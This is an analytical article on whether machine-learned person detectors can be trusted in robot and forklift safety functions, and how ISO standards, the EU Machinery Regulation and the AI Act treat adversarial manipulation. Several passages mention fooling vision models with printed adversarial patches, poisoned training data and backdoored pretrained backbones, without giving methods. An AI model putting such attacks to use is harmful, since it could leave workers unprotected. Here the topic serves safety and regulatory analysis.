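EHS Today's article argues that AI should never decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker. Its better argument is that a safety function must behave predictably when something fails, and nobody can prove that a learned model will do so because nobody can list in advance all the scenes in which it will be wrong. The article also compares the risk with chatbots that invent facts, but this analogy is loose because a detector that misses a person is not inventing anything.

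Suppose people enter a robot's zone ten times an hour and the robot stops only if a learned model recognises them. To meet performance level d, the model must miss fewer than one entry in ten million. Showing this by testing, at 95% confidence, would take about 30 million entries without a miss, or roughly 340 years for one robot running continuously. For scanners, engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known reliability of the parts and how well the self-tests catch faults. This calculation does not cover a neural network's errors, which mostly come from what is in the image, and an attacker who chooses the image can make those errors more likely.

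This position suits companies that make conventional scanners or sell wheeled warehouse robots that use them. If buyers accepted it, suppliers of humanoid robots that depend on AI would have to wait.

Supporters of newer sensors point out that safety equipment no longer has to rely on a flat beam near the floor. McLeod (2026), in *Machine Guarding*, presents a fenceless system from Sensory Robotics in the field of time-of-flight cameras, which measure distance at every pixel. The sensor maker SICK already sells a 3D time-of-flight camera certified to performance level c, one level below d. Both companies profit when factories replace fences with sensors.

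Certified 3D sensing partly solves the problem of arms above the scanner. But it gives only limited support for learned recognition, because a sensor can measure that something occupies a space without identifying it. A certificate for the distance measurement does not cover a model that later decides whether the object is human.

The best argument for learned recognition is that some machines cannot use a fixed zone. A forklift with a driver works centimetres from racks and often close to other workers, so a scanner that stopped it for every nearby object would make it useless. Without a learned emergency brake, only the driver's attention would protect people nearby. Cars are in the same position. In AAA's latest night tests, automatic braking avoided only 60% of collisions, a rate that would fail any industrial performance level but would still prevent many injuries. Forklift, car and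 humanoid makers have a commercial interest in this argument, since it lets them sell machines for places where no certified alternative exists.

Much of the disagreement over whether safety functions should ever depend on recognising a person disappears once designers separate two uses of a model's label. The label can be used to add caution, for example by slowing the robot when the model recognises a person outside the scanner's field. If an attack defeats the model, the robot loses that extra caution but keeps the scanner's stop. The label can also be used to reduce caution, as in the proposal by Himmelsbach and colleagues to shorten the separation distance for anything that isn't human. The whole safety function is then only as reliable as the model, so the case for never depending on recognition is strong here, but it is weak where the label only adds caution.

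The remaining robots have no other safeguard if the model fails. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift driver who brakes in time after the forklift's AI misses a colleague. The comparison is misleading for a humanoid or delivery robot, which has no driver on board. Its maker would have to limit its speed, weight and force until a missed person was unlikely to be hurt, or prove far more about its detector than anyone has so far. Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, want legal duties to test AI used in safety functions and to record its failures, rather than a ban on using it there.

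### What the standards and laws cover in December 2026

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but a manufacturer that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised is legally presumed to comply. The table separates texts on deliberate manipulation from those that mostly assume faults and accidents.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|
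| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Published | Cybersecurity where it affects safety, with no specific test for manipulated images |
| ISO 3691-4, driverless trucks | Published | Requirements based on faults and foreseeable conditions |
| ISO 25785-1, robots that balance actively | In development | Not settled |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Requires resistance to foreseeable malicious attempts |
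| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Machinery requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Names adversarial examples |

Traditional safety standards depend little on recognition. In ISO 3691-4, for example, "personnel detection" is tested with two cylinders, one upright and about as thick as a leg, the other lying down and about as thick as a body. A scanner passes this test without recognising people, whereas a camera model trained on photographs of people could fail it. The standard sets performance level d for this function, which limits random failures but does not specify how often the function must succeed against an attacker.

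The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements where they affect robot safety. These mainly concern unauthorised access to the robot's controls and settings. An attack with a printed patch needs no such access, so a robot could meet the requirements and still be vulnerable to it. ISO is drafting a separate standard for legged robots, and EHS Today wrote in July 2026 that humanoid safety standards were only beginning to develop.

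The Machinery Regulation is law, and goes further than the older standards. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and covers most industrial and service robots sold in the EU. It excludes road vehicles, many household appliances and machines built for temporary research in laboratories. Two of its requirements concern manipulation:

- Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software.
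- Control systems must withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate.

An adversarial patch doesn't alter the software or stored data, so the duty to prevent corruption probably doesn't cover it. The duty on control systems plausibly applies, because a patch is an outside influence and researchers have published such attacks for years. But the regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples, and a manufacturer could argue that an attack requiring the model's parameters isn't reasonably foreseeable.

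The regulation also requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to allow recording of the safety-related decisions their software makes, and to keep those records for a year. The records would help investigators tell an attack from an ordinary error, but their only purpose is to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the regulation doesn't give an injured worker or a safety representative a right to see them.

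### Two years until the AI Act's duties reach machinery

Article 15 of the AI Act, the clearest of these rules, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", such as adversarial patches. The article also covers poisoned training data and pretrained components that have been tampered with, which would include a public vision backbone with a backdoor.

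In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act so that its duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the EU recognises machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can use standards developed under the AI Act to show compliance.

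Ståhl and Romani call the result a regulatory limbo and blame lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, which wanted simpler rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the new law, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. The dates partly support both accounts. The amendment also moved the Act's high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery loses little time compared with them, but under the original Act those duties would have applied to machinery from August 2027. The new Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about 18 months without any requirement that mentions adversarial examples, and the eventual wording of any such requirement depends on a text that the Commission has yet to adopt.

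A vague phrase could leave some robots outside these duties even after 2028. According to a European Parliament summary, outside assessment is compulsory for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour and that its meaning is disputed. Most person detectors are trained before the robot is sold and do not change afterwards. If the phrase covers only systems that keep learning, such a detector would count as an ordinary device for detecting people, which manufacturers can assess themselves if they follow recognised standards.

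Whether the requirement to resist adversarial examples applies may also depend on the same phrase. The AI Act treats a product's safety component as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment, and the new machinery requirements will use that definition. On the narrow reading of the phrase, a manufacturer could argue that a robot is exempt if its only protection for people is a fixed, pretrained detector. Yet a model that never changes gives an attacker more time to find a pattern that defeats it.
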